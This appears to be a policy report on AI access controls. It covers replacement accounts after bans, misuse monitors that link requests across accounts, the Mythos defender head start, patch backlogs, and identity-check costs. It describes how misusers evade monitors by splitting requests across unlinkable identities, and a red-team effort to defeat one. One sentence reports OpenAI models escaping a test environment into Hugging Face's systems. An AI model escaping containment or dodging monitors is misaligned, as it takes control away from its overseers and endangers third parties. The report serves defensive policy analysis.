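Clymer and colleagues model a lone novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count only projects that last more than two weeks, and they assume that the assistant affects the risk only through time. An organised group can have some members open accounts while others use them, so bans may cost it mostly money. The results for novices are therefore weak evidence about such a group.

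Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", even for novices. They warn that the argument is hard to make when a few requests could cause serious harm or when harm could follow within days.

A slow misuse project gives the developer time to react. In one simulation, someone discovers a method that defeats every safeguard at once. Risk takes about three months to pass the developer's limit, because novices still need time to finish their projects. The hypothetical developer promises to fix such problems within a month, and can restrict access if it finds no other solution. The three-month figure depends on the chosen parameters, but a developer could use this kind of simulation to check whether its response is fast enough.

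### Making replacement accounts harder to get

A misuser may pay less than a dollar per account to pass a one-dollar identity check if one phone number, device or network address can support several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) examines this case.

In the simplest model, a shared resource costs *K* and supports up to *m* accounts, and each account also has a cost *c* that can't be shared. An attacker who puts *m* accounts on each resource pays *K* ÷ *m* + *c* per account, compared with *K* + *c* without sharing.

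Suppose a phone number costs $1 and supports five accounts, and each account costs another 20 cents. A provider that assumes one number per account would expect ten accounts to cost an attacker $12, but the attacker needs only two numbers and pays $4.

Raising the price of phone numbers would mostly hurt honest customers. If a number cost $2 rather than $1, a customer with one account would pay a dollar more, while the attacker would pay only 20 cents more per account. If the provider instead allowed only one account per number, the attacker's cost per account would rise from 40 cents to $1.20, and the honest customer would pay no more than before.

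Using published phone-verification prices, Maleki and colleagues find that estimates based on one phone number per account overstate an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. A provider that used such an estimate in its risk model would overestimate how much its bans cost attackers.

They also studied Tor, a network that hides internet users' locations by passing traffic through volunteers' servers. In 2023 Tor raised the number of servers it allowed per internet address from two to eight. In their model, this cut the cost of one type of attack by 8% to 72%. The cut was larger when addresses were expensive compared with servers, because attackers then saved more by running several servers on each address.

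The calculations cover accounts held at the same time, not replacements for banned ones. The cost of a replacement depends largely on what the provider bans. If it blocks the account but accepts the same phone number, card or passport again, the misuser pays only for what can't be reused. Blocking those too makes the misuser buy everything again.

A provider could also design a waiting period that a misuser can't complete for many accounts at once. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a timed session in which a remote system checks a person's identity at the beginning and the end. The design is for individual high-risk submissions, but a provider could require something similar before issuing a replacement for a banned account.

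Hiring people to sit through the sessions would shorten the calendar time, but each session would still take up someone's time, whereas an ordinary waiting period needs no one to be present. If each session lasted two hours and wages were $15 an hour, 100 accounts would cost $3,000 in wages.

*Flow-by-Flow* acknowledges that this kind of wait doesn't affect rich and poor applicants equally. A criminal business could treat $3,000 as a routine expense, while someone with two jobs might struggle to find two free hours.

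### Monitoring a user's whole history

Bans depend on the provider noticing misuse, which is harder when every request looks innocent by itself. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. Asking for help with a cover letter or an interview question is ordinary, so the fraud becomes visible only when someone connects the requests.

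Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old they are. Whenever the user sends a new request, another model evaluates the stored prompts together to assess the user rather than the individual request.

Judging users by their stored prompts worked better than judging prompts one at a time, though how much better depended on the model. When a large Llama model judged single prompts, it ranked a harmful one as more suspicious than a harmless one 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When it judged users by their stored prompts, it ranked them correctly 86% of the time. A smaller model trained for the task improved only from 76% to 79%. Users could still make their history look more ordinary, which led to many more false alarms.

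The experiment assumed that the provider could trace all of a person's requests to one identity. Unless the provider can link a user's accounts, a new account starts with an empty history. An easily obtained replacement account therefore lets a misuser regain access after a ban and hides their earlier requests from the monitor.

Brown and colleagues argue that changing accounts often has drawbacks for the user, since each new account may need another payment method and the switching can look unusual. They suggest that providers may want to make disposable identities harder to obtain, for example with stronger identity or payment checks. They didn't test such checks, so their results support the need for a stable identity but don't show which check would provide one.

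### Connecting accounts by what they do

A monitor can sometimes link accounts without knowing who owns them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested one that groups similar activity from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. They compared it with a monitor that saw one conversation at a time, using a mix of simulated cyber misuse and ordinary conversations.

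| Ordinary conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Misuse campaigns caught | Ordinary conversations with a wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The table counts a campaign as caught if the monitor blocked even one of its harmful requests, so some of these campaigns may have got useful answers before the block. The advantage also shrinks as ordinary traffic grows, and a large provider may have far more than 100 ordinary conversations for each harmful one.

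Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, using more than 1,100 user IDs. The monitor still caught some repeated attempts after they changed IDs, because people tend to reuse methods that have worked before. Linking accounts by behaviour can partly make up for weak identity checks, at least against people who reuse their methods.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. When a service couldn't link a misuser's identities, all ten monitoring policies tested either missed misuse or blocked too many legitimate requests. The paper's possible remedies include reliable identity links and costs for new identities.

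The two sets of results are compatible. A monitor can link accounts by their behaviour if their owner leaves a recognisable pattern, but a careful owner may not leave one. An identity check doesn't depend on such a pattern, but it fails if the owner uses other people's documents. Even when a monitor correctly links a group of accounts, banning them achieves little if their owner can replace them in ten minutes.

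### Records, cloud platforms and false alarms

A monitor can use only the history that the provider keeps. If the provider deletes all records after 30 days, as Anthropic does by default for approved users of Mythos, it will have lost the first 20 days of a 50-day project by the time the project ends. A longer waiting period could make this worse by spreading the same requests over more weeks. Keeping a short list of suspicious prompts for longer would preserve some evidence without storing every conversation, but those prompts may be among the user's most sensitive.

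A banned user may also regain access through another company that sells the same model. If the companies don't share information about users, each may see too little of the person's history to act. Getting around a ban is then only as hard as the easiest route back, however strict the developer's own checks are.

Sharing names or passport numbers would help companies recognise a banned person, but it would also spread personal data and any mistakes between them. Friedman and Resnick's proposed once-in-a-lifetime identifiers would keep names private, but mistaken bans would still spread between companies.

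False alarms limit how readily a provider can ban users. Suppose a service has a million users, 100 of whom misuse it, and its monitor flags 90% of the misusers and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 misusers and about 10,000 honest users. If the provider banned everyone flagged, more than 99% of its bans would be mistakes.

Waiting for a second alarm would help if false alarms were random, since only about 100 honest users would trigger two. But false alarms are unlikely to be random, because a security researcher or virologist may trigger the monitor every working day. Some honest users would therefore soon be back on the list.

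Stronger identity checks make wrongful bans more serious. A user loses little if they can open another account in ten minutes, but if the provider has blocked their passport, an appeal may be their only way back. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer first suspends the account temporarily, then warns the user, and bans them only if the suspicious requests continue. A person reviews the worst cases before the developer reports anyone to the police. These steps give honest users a chance to explain, but they give misusers more time before the ban.

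### Would a period of closer monitoring help?

A provider could combine a delay with monitoring by putting new accounts on probation. New customers could use the API at low limits while the provider checked their requests more thoroughly than those of established customers. The provider could then judge new customers by their behaviour, which it cannot do if their accounts sit idle during a waiting period.

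Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Watson (1999) in which new partners begin with low stakes and trust each other more over time. Each partner has a reason to behave well, because cheating would mean starting again at low stakes with someone else. Probation gives API customers a similar reason if they would have to repeat it after a ban.

Monitoring new accounts more closely could also take less work than monitoring every account more closely. If accounts less than a month old produced a tenth of all requests, a provider could check all of those requests with about as much work as checking a random tenth of its total traffic. But someone planning misuse can behave well until probation ends, as fraudsters do when they build up a good credit record, so the provider would need to keep enough of the account's history to notice a sudden change.

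The monitoring experiments by the two Brown teams don't show whether probation works, because they didn't compare closer checks on new accounts with ordinary checks. Like probation, Anthropic's Evaluation tier starts some newcomers on lower limits, but lower limits alone don't involve closer monitoring. Wikipedia's trial tested a restriction on publishing articles, not the effect of watching newcomers more closely.

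The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* suggests how a provider could test these controls properly. The institute wants developers to state what their safeguards must prevent and which misusers they have in mind, list the safeguards, and gather evidence that they work. It recommends having outsiders collect or review that evidence and repeating the assessment regularly, because misusers find new methods. Developers should then explain why they think the evidence is sufficient, and ideally publish a version with sensitive details removed.

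The institute distinguishes safeguards that keep misusers out of a system from those that stop them getting harmful results once they are in. Identity checks and bans do the first, and a monitor that blocks answers does the second. Probation involves both, so a provider would need to measure how long a banned user takes to return and how much harmful help a new account can get before it is banned.

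A provider could replace the requirement to "prevent abuse", which is too vague to test, with a specific one: a lone novice with $30,000 should need at least three days to replace a banned account. It could then pay outsiders to try replacing one, as in Clymer and colleagues' ban evaluation, and repeat the test whenever account sellers find a new method.

To test probation itself, the provider could randomly assign half of its new accounts to 30 days of closer monitoring and treat the other half as usual. It would then have to check a sample from both groups equally thoroughly rather than just count bans, because closer monitoring finds more misuse even if the amount of misuse is the same. The checks would have to continue after the 30 days to see whether misusers had waited for probation to end.

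## Does releasing a model to defenders first buy useful time?

Some delays are meant to give defenders a head start rather than to deter misusers. If attackers will probably get a dangerous ability within a year whatever one developer does, defenders can use that year to repair the weaknesses attackers would exploit. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with Mythos, which found security flaws much faster than people could fix them. Some large organisations repaired their own software quickly, but by November the maintainers of open-source software had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

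### Earlier delayed releases

OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator, in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it to write fake news and spam. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Two computer scientists from Brown University had already released their own copy in August, so the last stage of the delay held back very little. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That may be because the delay gave people time to prepare or because GPT-2 was never very dangerous, but we can't tell which from a single release.

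In June 2020 OpenAI put GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, behind an API with a waiting list. It dropped the list in November 2021, saying its progress on safeguards had made this possible. In July 2022, about two years after GPT-3 appeared, an international research group published BLOOM, a model of about the same size that anyone could download.

The researcher Toby Shevlane called this kind of arrangement "structured access" in a 2022 paper. Shevlane argued that developers should offer powerful models through a controlled service instead of publishing them, because a developer can tighten the rules of a service but can't recall a published file. In 2023 Bucknall and Trager argued that ordinary APIs give outside safety researchers too little access to study a model properly. Critics of the Mythos rollout make a similar complaint.

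### The Mythos rollout

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, offering up to $100 million in free use of an early version called Mythos Preview. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic invites about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries |
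| 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic withdraws Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5 |
| 21 August | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code |
| 6 October | Vetted security teams can apply for access at three levels |
| November | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2 |

In June, Anthropic responded to the US export controls, which covered only foreign users, by switching both models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans.

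In August Anthropic began offering Mythos's results without direct access to the model. Customers can have Mythos look for flaws in their own code and suggest repairs, but they can't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk, because a malicious user can't steer the model. Other security companies can build Mythos into their products in the same way.

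OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to the October analysis in *Lawfare*. The model was on general sale by the end of July. The government's framework asks companies for access up to 30 days before release. That may be enough time for officials to test a model, but Glasswing's partners had more than a month to repair software.

### The case for a head start

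Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time before a dangerous ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". Training the best model costs more each year, but reproducing any particular ability quickly gets cheaper. A permanent ban on dangerous models, such as those that can help a novice hack a power grid, would therefore have to cover more people and smaller computers every year. Toner expects such a ban to be invasive and ineffective, but thinks a temporary delay is worth having. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had similarly argued that controlling who gets AI becomes less feasible as more developers build it, so society also needs to adapt.

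In Toner's account, the buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a particular ability, which may be before any model has it:

length of the buffer = date the ability becomes widely available − date people can clearly foresee it

A developer can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of the ability or by testing for early signs of it. For AI hacking, the buffer began before Glasswing. In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at cybersecurity tasks, according to *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026).

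*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) uses the term "differential access" for arrangements that help defenders more than attackers. Ee and Kraprayoon helped coin the term in a May 2025 report, which recommends promoting low-risk tools widely, managing access to riskier ones, and denying the most dangerous to all but a few defenders. Denying those tools to everyone would leave defenders weaker when attackers eventually got a similar model. The report also proposes early access for a small group of "keystone defenders", whose software many others depend on. It suggests Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which later joined Glasswing.

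A head start works only if it lasts longer than the repairs take. The people responsible for vulnerable software must also be able to use the model or its results, and have enough staff to act on them.

### How long does the lead last?

Estimates of the lead mostly fall between six months and a year. Ee and Kraprayoon put the usual lag of open-weight models at about eight months. In June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, says most assessments put China slightly less than a year from matching these abilities, if it hasn't already.

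British and American government testers examined part of this question in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results. The testers gave models 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 could not use any of them to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so with an average of 20. But it did complete a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models.

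The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers of those models would have gotten less help from them. Even so, three months into Glasswing, the lead was still large for writing new exploits but had begun to disappear for breaking into poorly protected networks. The lead has probably shrunk since.

Anthropic's own releases can also shorten defenders' lead. Fable 5 was available to the public by mid-June, little more than two months after Glasswing began, so defenders had only about that long a head start on anyone who could get past its safeguards.

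Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, states that severe bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, because most of those bugs had no patch yet and the two-week figure presumably covers only those that did. Users must then install the fix. In October *Infosecurity Magazine* reported a Moody's finding that flaws attackers exploit typically take three months to patch. On these figures, an eight-month lead is long enough to repair one flaw, but a 30-day lead might allow someone to write the fix without getting it onto most computers.

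A private head start is particularly useful because publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a 2025 count in which attackers had exploited 29% of the flaws by the day the flaws were made public. Defenders who waited for the public notice of those flaws were too late to act before the first attacks.

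### Who gets the head start?

By June Anthropic had invited about 200 organisations, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced tools. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, objected that most countries had no access. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos and Anthropic had offered access to the EU, but few other governments had similar arrangements.

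Anthropic replies that fixing widely used software protects people who have no access to the model. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people. If Anthropic can vet only 200 organisations, it makes sense to choose those whose repairs would protect the most people.

Early access for defenders helps less with software that only one hospital or government uses, since Apple and Microsoft won't be searching it for flaws. Many hospitals, water companies and ports also have too few security staff to test and install fixes quickly. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to help pay for tools designed for such organisations and send engineers to set them up. In *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call Glasswing and OpenAI's programme important but limited, and want the US government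 to lead a larger effort.

Offering Mythos through security products helps with part of this problem, since a hospital can use a product without joining a select group. But foreign defenders still depend on American permission. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access in June without warning or contractual remedy. They recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access and prepare to use open-weight models as a fallback.

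### Can defenders fix what they find?

By late May, Anthropic had reported that partners found more than 10,000 severe flaws, and by October it had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities for April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Both totals include flaws whether or not they were fixed.

Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. It was well prepared to handle the extra bugs that Mythos supplied. Pesoli and colleagues point out that Mozilla already had systems for reproducing bugs, removing duplicates, checking patches and sending out updates.

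Companies can also do much of this work with public models. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's Claude Security product, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mainly in their own code. This gives some support to R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new*, which argues that repairing known flaws quickly is more effective than restricting the best tools, because it better protects organisations whichever model attackers use.

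Open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers, have a much worse record. Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws it has found in their software on a public dashboard. The early figures come from the May report and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list that reproduced the dashboard's first counts.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
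|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more.

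The real backlog may be smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, some are probably wrong, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But at about three patches a day, even an eight-month lead would produce fewer than 800. Doubling the number of patches a day would help as much as doubling the lead, without making anyone wait longer for the model.

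Pesoli and colleagues use a simple cost model to explain why better AI hasn't removed the bottleneck:

cost per accepted fix = (finding + checking + preparing a repair + maintainers' review) ÷ number of real flaws

AI has made searching for flaws cheap. In one Mythos search, 1,000 runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, or at most about $400 to $800 each. Checking the findings can cost more. In an earlier project with Mozilla, Anthropic submitted 112 reports and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert takes between half an hour and two hours to check each report, at $100 to $250 an hour. At those rates, checking would cost between $255 and $2,545 for every real flaw. Cheaper searching alone may therefore not help much. If finding a flaw costs $500 and everything else costs $1,500, free searches would reduce the total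 by only a quarter.

Volunteers often do the checking. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that security reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, doubled in a year. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly to give them time to write patches. Anthropic has since put $35 million in model credits into a fund for open-source security. Credits can pay for searches and draft repairs, but someone who knows the project still has to decide whether a change is safe.

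### The danger of a private backlog

A head start can itself create a risk, because a few organisations end up with details of thousands of unrepaired flaws, which anyone who stole them could use immediately. By November outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings as real, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers after such a review. Some of the others were duplicates, and Anthropic may have reported some directly. Still, Anthropic says many confirmed flaws remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them.

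Other people may find the same flaws in the meantime. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by a company that tracks software flaws, found that the number of flaws Anthropic had marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between 8 September and 2 November. If honest researchers are finding them independently, attackers probably can too. But Anthropic updates its public list in large batches, so part of the jump may be overdue record-keeping.

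The best reply is that Mythos didn't create these flaws, and an attacker with a similar model could still find them if Anthropic stopped searching. A more practical answer is to search only as fast as people can repair what is found. Anthropic took a step toward this in October with a free scanner that open-source maintainers can request when they are ready for the results, though they then have to check the findings themselves.

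Keeping customers away from a model also doesn't protect anyone from accidents during the developer's own tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models, running with reduced safeguards, had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI for isolating the test poorly and argue that regulators pay too little attention to how companies run such models.

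### Checking Anthropic's claims

Outsiders can check only part of what Anthropic says Glasswing has achieved. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic replies that publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, so it instead publishes a hash, a code computed from each finding's details. Once it releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them.

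A hash can't show in advance whether a flaw is serious or even real. Anthropic's list had 7,349 entries in November, while its count for partners was 129,000 flaws. The larger number comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't confirm the partner count or the multiplier.

The public figures don't always agree. VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed on Anthropic's detailed list, while the dashboard's summary gives 629 patched. Anthropic also says reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked. But according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, rejected 19 of the first 34 reports assessed and confirmed six as minor flaws. The two measures differ because Anthropic's rate counts duplicates and bugs that a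 maintainer may see no reason to fix, which makes Stenberg's more useful to a volunteer deciding how to spend their time.

VulnCheck also doubts that the flaws are as dangerous as Anthropic suggested. It linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. That could mean most were of little use to attackers, or that defenders fixed them in time. The exploitation rate is also close to normal. Attackers had exploited about 1% of all flaws published in 2025 by the end of that year, which would be about four out of 442.

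Pesoli and colleagues want developers to publish how many flaws they report to maintainers, how many of those reports maintainers accept, how serious the accepted flaws are, how many get fixed and how many hours the work takes. Developers can publish these totals without describing any unfixed flaw. Outsiders could use the number of fixes per hour of maintainers' time to estimate how many more flaws would get fixed during another month's delay, and whether paying for more maintainers would get them fixed sooner.

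## What do waits and checks cost legitimate users?

Most legitimate users lose little to a waiting period or an identity check, but a few lose an account they pay for or a tool their job depends on. A wait delays access. An identity check usually takes only minutes, but it can reject genuine people, exclude those without the right documents and leave copies of passports that thieves could steal. Wrongful rejection is the best measured of these problems. In a US government test of five commercial products, even the best rejected about one genuine user in ten.

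### Lost time

In *API account active for two months but still Tier 1*, another user said that the customer who was still at OpenAI's lowest paid tier after two months could probably have triggered a recheck by buying another $5 of credit. Someone who had paid $100 on the first day had to use some of that credit before they could buy more and trigger the check, because an account at that tier could hold no more than $100.

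The two-month customer probably lost little. They spent about $35 a month, well below the tier's $100 monthly limit, and may only have had slower service. A start-up with a product ready to launch could have lost much more from the same delay. Posts like this help explain how delays happen, but they can't be used to estimate how common delays are, because people whose accounts moved up on time had no reason to post.

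OpenAI has since dropped its published waits, so many of the longest delays now come from reviews for restricted capabilities. Anthropic says high demand is pushing reviews for Red Team Access, its access level for authorised attacks, past the two-week target. A testing firm then needs separate approval for each service it offers clients, which takes about another week. Even if Anthropic meets both targets, the firm waits about three weeks before it can start client work.

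A clerical mistake can add to the delay. Applicants can't edit or withdraw a submitted application, and approval doesn't carry over to a company's other Anthropic accounts. A company that applied from the wrong account may have to apply again.

### Wrongful rejection

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested the kind of check that AI companies use. The General Services Administration, a US government agency, recruited 3,991 people for the study. Each participant used their own phone to photograph an identity document and take a selfie, and did this once for each of five commercial products, in random order. The researchers counted how often each product rejected a genuine person, and tested whether any demographic group's rate differed from the average by more than chance would explain.

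| Product's code name | Genuine users rejected | Groups with a clearly different rate |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Lower for Asian American and Pacific Islander participants |
| Dingo | 15.8% | Higher for Black participants and people with the darkest skin tones |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None |

Participants never learned whether they had passed, so they had no reason to try again as a real customer would. The causes of failure often persist between attempts. Someone with a scratched licence, a poor camera or a face the software handles badly may fail every time. The share of people who fail three times in a row is therefore probably higher than the 0.1% or so expected if each attempt had an independent 10.5% chance of failing.

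The study may also understate the problem, because it left out people who gave up before trying all five products. It didn't report how well the products caught impostors, so a high rejection rate isn't evidence of strict security. The vendors are anonymous, so Persona, which checks identities for OpenAI and Anthropic, may not be among them.

How much a rejection harms a customer depends on what they can do next. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a result and that it can't provide more details about a particular decision. Retries and appeals are available only in some cases, but rejected customers keep the access they already had. Anthropic's written policy is more forgiving. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, users get several attempts and can then ask for help through a form.

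In a forum discussion called *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, developers described getting stuck in the checks OpenAI introduced in 2025. One had submitted a blurry photo of a driving licence and could not try again, because the site kept producing the same expired link. Another had bought credit to test two new models and could not use them. Persona's support team told a third to contact OpenAI, whose support had not replied for days. At least one person eventually passed the checks. These posts come from the launch of a new system and mostly from people it had failed, so they can't be used to estimate the overall failure rate.

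Passing a check does not always help. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (surprisetalk, 2026), a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, the user gavinray reported completing OpenAI's verification for security work without gaining anything in the API. The comment appeared on the day OpenAI announced an expansion of the programme, so the access may have arrived later. OpenAI warns that a completed check can take time to appear across its products.

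Approved users can also lose access by mistake. SentiSense's news summary *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* relays a TechCrunch report that five researchers lost access to OpenAI's security programme. OpenAI blamed a technical error and told one of the researchers that OpenAI was at fault.

### People without the right papers

Both companies require a physical, government-issued photo ID and refuse digital driving licences, temporary paper IDs and student cards. Most adults in rich countries have one, but a student without a passport or driving licence may not, and someone replacing a licence may have to wait for the new card.

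Some people with valid documents still lose access. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes complaints from people Anthropic banned immediately after they uploaded Russian passports. One said he lived in New Zealand, where Claude is available, on a four-year visa. Anthropic had charged him for a subscription two days before the ban. Others reported similar bans in Georgia and Armenia, and one said an appeal had failed.

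Anthropic had not commented, and its list of supported countries does not mention citizenship. A letter to one banned user cited signals of a policy violation but did not specify them. Some people with Chinese passports passed the check, although Claude is not available in China either. The bans may therefore have had causes other than citizenship, but the people affected had no good way to find out.

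People can also be ineligible because of who employs them. Anthropic bars employees of Russian companies from using Claude, even if they work abroad. The rule dates back to 2025, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026).

Independent researchers cannot get many restricted capabilities, because these are open only to organisations. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic now accepts new individual applicants at its higher access levels. When OpenAI widened its security programme in April, its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios.

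Anthropic requires two certified testers for Red Team Access, so someone who works alone would not qualify even by registering a company, unless the company had a recognised credential, such as a recent credit for finding a flaw. This favours a researcher with an established reputation over an equally capable one who is just starting out.

Researchers excluded by these rules must work within the ordinary safeguards. When OpenAI launched its security programme, it acknowledged that its filters might affect legitimate work while it adjusted them. In July 2026, Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* reported that some security researchers were leaving restricted American models for open models, including Chinese ones, that they can run without a provider's oversight.

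### What happens to the copies of passports?

Some customers object to handing over a passport even if the check works perfectly, because the copy may later leak. The chat service Discord had such a leak in 2025. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), an intruder may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which an outside customer service firm had been using to review appeals about users' ages. The intruder also tried to extort a ransom from Discord.

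The scale and cause of the breach are disputed. SecurityWeek reported that the hackers claimed to have more than two million ID photos. Proton, which sells privacy software, noted that the customer service firm, 5CA, denied that hackers had entered its systems or that it had handled IDs for Discord. But 5CA also said human error might have contributed.

Discord later tested Persona's age checks, and according to Fortune (2026), information from that test could be stored for up to seven days. Anthropic says Persona holds Claude users' documents and selfies, and that Anthropic staff view them on Persona's systems when needed, for example during an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train models on them. It decides how long Persona keeps them, but its help page doesn't give a number of days.

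Anthropic may also ask for a facial geometry template, a set of measurements that software uses to recognise a face, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). If that template is stolen, the customer can't replace their face the way they could replace a stolen passport.

Deleting the images sooner would reduce the damage from a breach. In the study by Fatima and colleagues, the vendors had to delete participants' data within 24 hours of each check. But a reviewer can't examine a photo the company has already deleted, so a customer who appealed a week later would have to upload it again. That seems a minor inconvenience, given that the photos in the Discord breach came from appeals.

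A company that lets each person verify only once must keep some record to recognise people who have already verified. It could store a code computed from the passport number instead of a copy of the passport. The calculation would need a secret key, stored separately. Without the key, a thief who stole the codes could try all one billion nine-digit numbers until one produced a match.

### When is a wait worth its cost?

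This example uses invented numbers to compare these costs with the harm that a wait prevents. A provider gets 100,000 sign-ups and makes each account wait seven days for full access. If each day costs the average account 50 cents in lost work, the total is 100,000 × 7 × $0.50 = $350,000. The wait is worthwhile only if it prevents at least that much harm.

Now suppose one sign-up in a thousand is a misuser, which makes 100 in all. If the wait deters ten of them, each must have been going to cause at least $35,000 of harm for the wait to break even. For a wait of *W* days that costs *c* per account each day, where *m* is the share of sign-ups who are misusers and *s* is the share of misusers deterred:

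harm per misuser needed to break even = *W* × *c* ÷ (*m* × *s*)

The next table gives the net benefit of the seven-day wait as the harm and the share deterred change.

| Misusers deterred | $1,000 of harm each | $10,000 of harm each | $100,000 of harm each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$349,000 | −$340,000 | −$250,000 |
| 10% | −$340,000 | −$250,000 | +$650,000 |
| 50% | −$300,000 | +$150,000 | +$4,650,000 |

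The wait looks best in the bottom right corner, where it deters half of a very harmful group. This case is also the least realistic, because people who plan serious harm are usually willing to wait.

Suppose 95 of the 100 misusers are casual and would each cause $1,000 of harm, while five are determined and would each cause $1 million. The wait deters 60% of the casual group, which prevents $57,000 of harm, and 1% of the determined group, which prevents an expected $50,000. The total of $107,000 is less than a third of the wait's cost.

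A provider that used averages would overestimate the benefit of the wait by a factor of 27. The average misuser in this example causes about $51,000 of harm, and the wait deters 57% of misusers, so it would appear to prevent $2.9 million of harm. The true figure is much lower because nearly everyone deterred is in the group that does little harm. It would be lower still if some of those people moved to another provider.

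Almost any wait can look worthwhile when the possible harm is very large, because even a reduction in risk too small to measure would have a high expected value. If misuse could cause a pandemic that cost $1 trillion, a wait that reduced the chance by one in a million would be worth $1 million. But the evidence on planned attacks gives little reason to think a week's wait would reduce the chance even that much.

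### A check only for dangerous requests

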